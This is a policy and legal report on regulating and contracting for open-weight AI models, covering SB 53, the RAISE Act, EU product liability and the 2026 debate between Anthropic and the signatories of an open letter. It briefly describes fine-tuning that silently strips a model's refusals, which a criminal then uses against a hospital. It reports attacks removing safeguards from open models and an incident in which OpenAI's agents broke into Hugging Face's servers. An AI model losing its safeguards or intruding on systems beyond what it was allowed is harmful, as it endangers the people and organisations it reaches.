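For models above that line, publishing weights counts as deployment, because the definition includes making a model available to others for modification or copying. The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and publish a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights. The law doesn't require a developer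 to recall published weights or to monitor what people do with them.

California counts later fine-tuning towards a model's total, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing the developer itself used. A customer that adds 10²² operations to someone else's frontier model therefore doesn't appear to become one. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have treated a company as the developer of a new model if it fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Like the EU's test, that threshold, close to a third of 10²⁶, would have missed low-compute attacks on safeguards.

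Under California's SB 53, Moonshot would have had light duties in 2026 even if K3 exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Its annualised revenue was $300 million in June, so its 2025 revenue was almost certainly below the law's $500 million threshold. Meta easily passes the revenue test, but a rough estimate puts Muse Spark Open's pretraining at less than a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The model would qualify only if reinforcement learning accounted for most of its total compute.

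New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the 15 days California generally allows. The version legislators first passed also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million in computing, so it would have applied to some derivatives but not to ordinary fine-tuning. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315, and a company operating there would need to check its definitions.

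California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. The law doesn't give people harmed by a modified model a new right to compensation, so they have to rely on general law and on whatever contracts the companies have signed.

### What private contracts do

The most important promises in these contracts are warranties and indemnities. A warranty is a promise that the product has certain qualities, and an indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses if a third party makes a claim.

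Open-weight licences give customers neither a warranty nor an indemnity. Under Apache 2.0, the developer supplies the work "as is", and the user alone is responsible for deciding whether it is suitable. A company may sell a warranty on a derivative, but only on its own behalf, and it must indemnify the original contributors against any resulting claims. The Llama 4 licence requires customers to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. K3's licence follows the MIT text, which also disclaims all warranties.

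Vendors of closed models often indemnify business customers against copyright claims, but are wary of covering modified models. OpenAI's business terms of late 2023, for example, excluded claims arising from customer-supplied training data or from fine-tuning by anyone other than OpenAI.

A vendor that delivers weights privately can negotiate a warranty, for example that the model scores at least 90% on the insurer's test letters and refuses 98% of a fixed set of harmful requests. The vendor will normally want the warranty to end when the insurer retrains the model, so the contract should specify who reruns the tests after each change, who pays, and who may put the model into service. It should also specify the number of runs, since Fraser and colleagues found that identical training runs gave noticeably different safety scores.

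A cap on liability can matter more than the warranty. Suppose the insurer pays a vendor $200,000 a year, the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, and a faulty model causes $3 million in losses. The insurer recovers at most $200,000, less than 7% of the losses, even if the vendor admits fault.

### Harm that neither side clearly answers for

Contracts bind only the companies that sign them. Suppose a software firm fine-tunes Muse Spark Open on harmless programming examples and sells a coding assistant. The training weakens the model's refusals without anyone noticing, and a criminal uses the assistant to break into a hospital's computers. The criminal is responsible but may never be found. Meta would point out that the model it released refused such requests, and the firm that it added nothing harmful. The firm used far too little compute to become a provider under the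 Commission's guidelines, which don't cover liability for harm anyway.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. But it can avoid liability if the defect lies in a part that its modification didn't affect. The directive excludes free and open-source software unless it is supplied commercially. It also covers only individuals' losses, so an injured patient might claim under it, but the hospital couldn't use it to recover business losses.

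That defence assumes that a product has separate parts, as a car has brakes and a radio, but fine-tuning all of a model's weights leaves no part that is clearly the customer's. An adapter makes the question easier, because an expert can remove it and send the base model the same requests. If the base model refuses 98 times in 100 and the adapted one 60 times, the adapter probably caused the difference. The hospital could then argue that the firm should have retested its model, and that Meta should have foreseen such a loss and warned its customers.

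Either argument needs evidence that the hospital doesn't have. The firm holds the modified weights, the training data and any logs it kept. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made such evidence easier to obtain, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025. Tests from before and after the fine-tuning could show whether it removed the refusals, but the AI Act's rules for model providers don't require a customer below the one-third threshold to run them.

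## What do supporters and critics of this practice disagree about?

In the last example, Meta gained a user and the software firm gained a cheap model it could adapt, but the hospital, which never chose to use Muse Spark Open, suffered the break-in. Supporters of open-weight releases think the benefits far outweigh such harms, and that open models also help likely victims defend themselves. Critics expect the harms to grow as models improve, and point out that nobody can reverse a release that turns out badly. Both sides set out their positions in late July 2026, when Kimi K3 had just "rattled Silicon Valley" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026) and some American officials were considering curbs on Chinese models.

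### The open letter

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, led the supporters. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter dated 24 July with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Reflection and Hugging Face. Microsoft's later copy (2026) has more than 250, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic is on neither list.

The signatories expect AI to develop as open-source software did. In the 1980s many people believed that software would improve only if companies kept tight control of their code, but open-source software now supports most of the internet. In their view, a start-up or a university can build on an open-weight model without paying to train one. A business can use a small specialised model for routine work and pay for the strongest only when it needs it. Chip makers, cloud providers and application companies can all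 build products around the same weights, and their competition lowers prices. Customers keep control of their data and can change suppliers without losing what they have built.

On safety, the signatories concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still consider openness the better course. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. They also say that outside researchers can examine an open model and help fix its weaknesses, whereas a closed model can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that if everyone relies on a few closed models, one failure affects everyone. The signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, to invest in shared datasets and tests, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

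### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", and would protect American developers from competition, which he said was never his goal.

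Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for war or repression, a danger that doesn't depend on whether it publishes the weights. He also fears that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open weights make this harder to prevent, because it is hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them once they are published. He wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to crack down on industrial-scale distillation of rivals' models. He also wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

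Both sides reject a ban and want targeted rules against unlawful distillation. Amodei accepts the signatories' points about access and customer control and, for some uses, about competition. They disagree about when a government should act. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Once the weights are public, the developer can't stop a harm after it has been demonstrated. But a test can keep a useful model private because of a danger that would never have materialised.

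Some of Anthropic's opponents think compulsory tests would effectively ban open-weight models. Iaso (2026) accuses the company of "advocating for what amounts to a ban" in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, a blog post drafted in late July. Whether that is fair depends on the standard for passing, which nobody has set. Hossain and colleagues found every open-weight model they attacked vulnerable to at least one method. If testers therefore judge an open model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, it can pass only if it lacks the dangerous ability, while a closed model with that ability might pass because of its filters and monitoring. In practice, such a rule would stop developers from releasing the weights of only their most dangerous models, since Amodei would exempt less capable models entirely. He also thinks new training methods may make open models safer, and cites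 research by Anthropic and AE Studio.

### What customers gain from holding the weights

Supporters have good evidence that open weights give customers more control than closed models do. Customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service will lose their fine-tuned models when OpenAI retires the base models. In the summer of 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the White House over a security flaw led to export controls that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios. A bank that depended on Fable had to wait or switch models, while one running downloaded weights on its own servers could carry on. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also lists regulated work, the analysis of sensitive data and authorised security testing as legitimate uses of open models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former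 technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can modify and study them more freely than closed ones.

The bank could get much of this control from a private contract, but it would depend on the vendor to renew it. It would also miss the competition among hosts, which pushes the price of a public model towards the cost of computing, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a paper from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Researchers without a contract would not get the weights.

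Many people use open-weight models through a service such as Vercel's gateway and never hold the weights. Open models reached a record 62% of tokens there on 22 August, according to Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*. People who use the models this way get lower prices and a choice of hosts, but they still send their data to somebody else. Stanford computer scientist James Landay warned Krywko that open-weight models of uncertain origin might "phone home" with users' data. The weights can't do that by themselves, but the software that runs them could, and so could an AI agent with internet access.

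The signatories advise businesses to save the most powerful AI for the few tasks that need it, which weakens the case for publishing the strongest models. By that advice, most businesses would lose little if only the most dangerous models stayed closed. The insurer's 27-billion-weight model isn't in dispute. Companies with harder work would lose more, and the developers of closed models would face less competition for that work.

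### Whether a few months is long enough

The four-to-seven-month gap AISI measured on cyber tasks helps defenders only if they can use the closed models in the meantime.

After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face tried in July to investigate with a commercial vendor's model, but the vendor's guardrails blocked the work. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that Hugging Face then switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2. The incident supports the signatories because it shows that defenders can't always use the better model, and because the attack came from a closed developer's own systems. It is one case, though, and vendors could address the problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted version. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that a national framework should get the most powerful tools to cyber defenders. If a model that is months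 behind is good enough for investigators, it may also be good enough for some attackers.

Biology is the harder case for the supporters, and the letter doesn't discuss it. Amodei worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defences take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. Suppose a defence takes two years to build and an open model follows a closed one by seven months. Even if developers start on the defence when the closed model appears, attackers would have the open model for 17 months before the defence is ready. Amodei presents this as a worry that rigorous testing should settle, so it supports testing more strongly than it supports any particular restriction.

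Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, or it will leave the field to China. Such models would help businesses that want safeguards but do less to stop criminals, who could keep downloading the least protected model available.

### Why the strongest models stay closed

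A developer that kept weights private only for safety would have little reason to hold back an old model once stronger ones were free to download. According to the Manhattan Institute's paper, the leading developers don't open even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. This fear is mostly commercial, although Amodei also treats distillation as a security problem because it helps China catch up. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma are partial exceptions, since their developers trained them as separate, smaller models.

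But commercial interest alone doesn't explain how Anthropic handled Mythos. In April it warned that the model was good at finding software vulnerabilities and strictly limited its release, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. A company thinking only of immediate sales would have sold the model to anyone who could pay. The safety motive is therefore more credible when a developer also restricts its paying customers than when it only keeps an outdated model unpublished.

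The Manhattan Institute proposes a bargain that would help show whether developers withhold weights for safety or for other reasons. Developers want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. A developer that refused to publish a model that had passed would need a reason other than safety. The institute acknowledges that the suitable range of capability is narrow, because the models must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones without endangering the public or the developer's business.

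### Who profits from each argument

Opponents accuse Anthropic of talking down open models to protect its own sales, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up shielding the largest companies from competitors, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

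Required evaluations can favour large companies even if everyone means well. If an evaluation cost $5 million, Anthropic would spend less than a hundredth of one per cent of its $65 billion annualised revenue on it, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 5%. Amodei's proposed exemption for less capable models would spare most small companies, but not a small one with a very capable model. His proposal would also bind Anthropic. Anthropic backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue, while OpenAI endorsed a version with neither provision.

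The letter's signatories also have money at stake. Besides Nvidia, they include Together AI, Fireworks, Baseten, Modal and DigitalOcean, which all sell access to open-weight models. DoorDash, a heavy user of Chinese models, also signed, as did Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects.

OpenAI's signature is hard to interpret. Shortly before the letter came out, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism". On 22 July Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open models. OpenAI signed a few days later, and The Decoder says the company is reportedly still lobbying against such models. Signing required little of OpenAI, since the letter commits nobody to publish anything.

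Each side's admissions against its own interest deserve more weight than its other claims. Amodei opposes a ban that would have removed some of his cheapest competitors, and the signatories acknowledge that nobody can control weights after release. The evidence that fine-tuning removes refusals, and AISI's estimate of the cyber gap, come largely from academics and a government institute with no model to sell, so neither side's finances are a reason to doubt them.

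### What Washington has done

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government tests of advanced models. According to The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*, officials told the main American developers in a closed meeting on 4 August that the tests would not cover open-weight models. News reports differed on whose models were exempt. The Straits Times reported that Chinese models were, while Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, and Xinhua, in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), reported that American models were. Both accounts can be true if the exemption covers every open-weight model, but the White House had no plans to publish the rules. Xinhua adds that an exempt model could still face review if its abilities improve sharply.

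The decision was a setback for Amodei, who wanted mandatory tests for both open and closed models. On the same day, five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on a law that would make tests permanent for the most advanced American models. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, defended a flexible approach and said a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. The exemption doesn't prevent the government from examining open models, since CAISI had tested Kimi K3 two weeks earlier.

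The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill to promote American open models, passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, according to its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026). It would direct the Commerce Department to study what hinders companies from using them and to report publicly on the risks of models from "foreign adversaries", including censorship, weak safeguards and help with weapons. Evans' summary mentions no ban. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calls the bill a double standard. The complaint has substance on one point, because, as Evans describes the bill, the department would compare foreign and American models on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance but assess only the foreign ones for misuse. A customer choosing between Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open would need misuse assessments of both.

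If the bill isn't law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear what the new majority will do about AI.

On 16 November the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips and required overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). These rules are close to what Amodei asked for. They make it harder for Chinese developers to train their next models but don't affect weights already published. In mid-October Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the government had not put Chinese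 open-weight developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies it names. Zhou describes a combination of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American models. Private American companies could still use Chinese weights, and in November Microsoft was adding another Moonshot model to its cloud.

### How a paid licence makes a model easier to regulate

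If the government decided to restrict Chinese models, the licence would affect how far it could go. According to Webster and Xu, Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official and export-control expert, considers it unclear whether courts would let the government forbid hosts to run weights they have simply downloaded, as the MIT licence allows.

Kimi K3's licence requires most hosts to sign a contract, which gives the US government more to act on. The government could put Moonshot on a sanctions list, or use the Commerce Department's little-used rule on information and communications technology to block transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries that it considers a security risk.

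| American user | Model under the MIT licence | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Host with over $20m in revenue | No contract for the government to block | Contract with Moonshot, which the government could block |
| Company running its own copy for its staff | No contract | No contract |
| Customer of the developer's own API | Contract with the developer | Contract with Moonshot |

The government would therefore gain the most control over hosts, and through them over customers who can't run K3 themselves. It would gain little control over a company that fine-tunes K3 on its own servers. A host might ignore the licence and keep selling access without a contract. Moonshot could sue for the breach, but the government would still face Harrell's question of whether it can forbid the use of a downloaded file.

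Such sanctions could also persuade Chinese developers to return to permissive licences. The developers would lose the revenue share, but American hosts could keep offering their models with less legal risk. Until the government decides, a company that expects to rely on a hosted Chinese model for several years faces less of this risk with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is under the MIT licence, than with K3.
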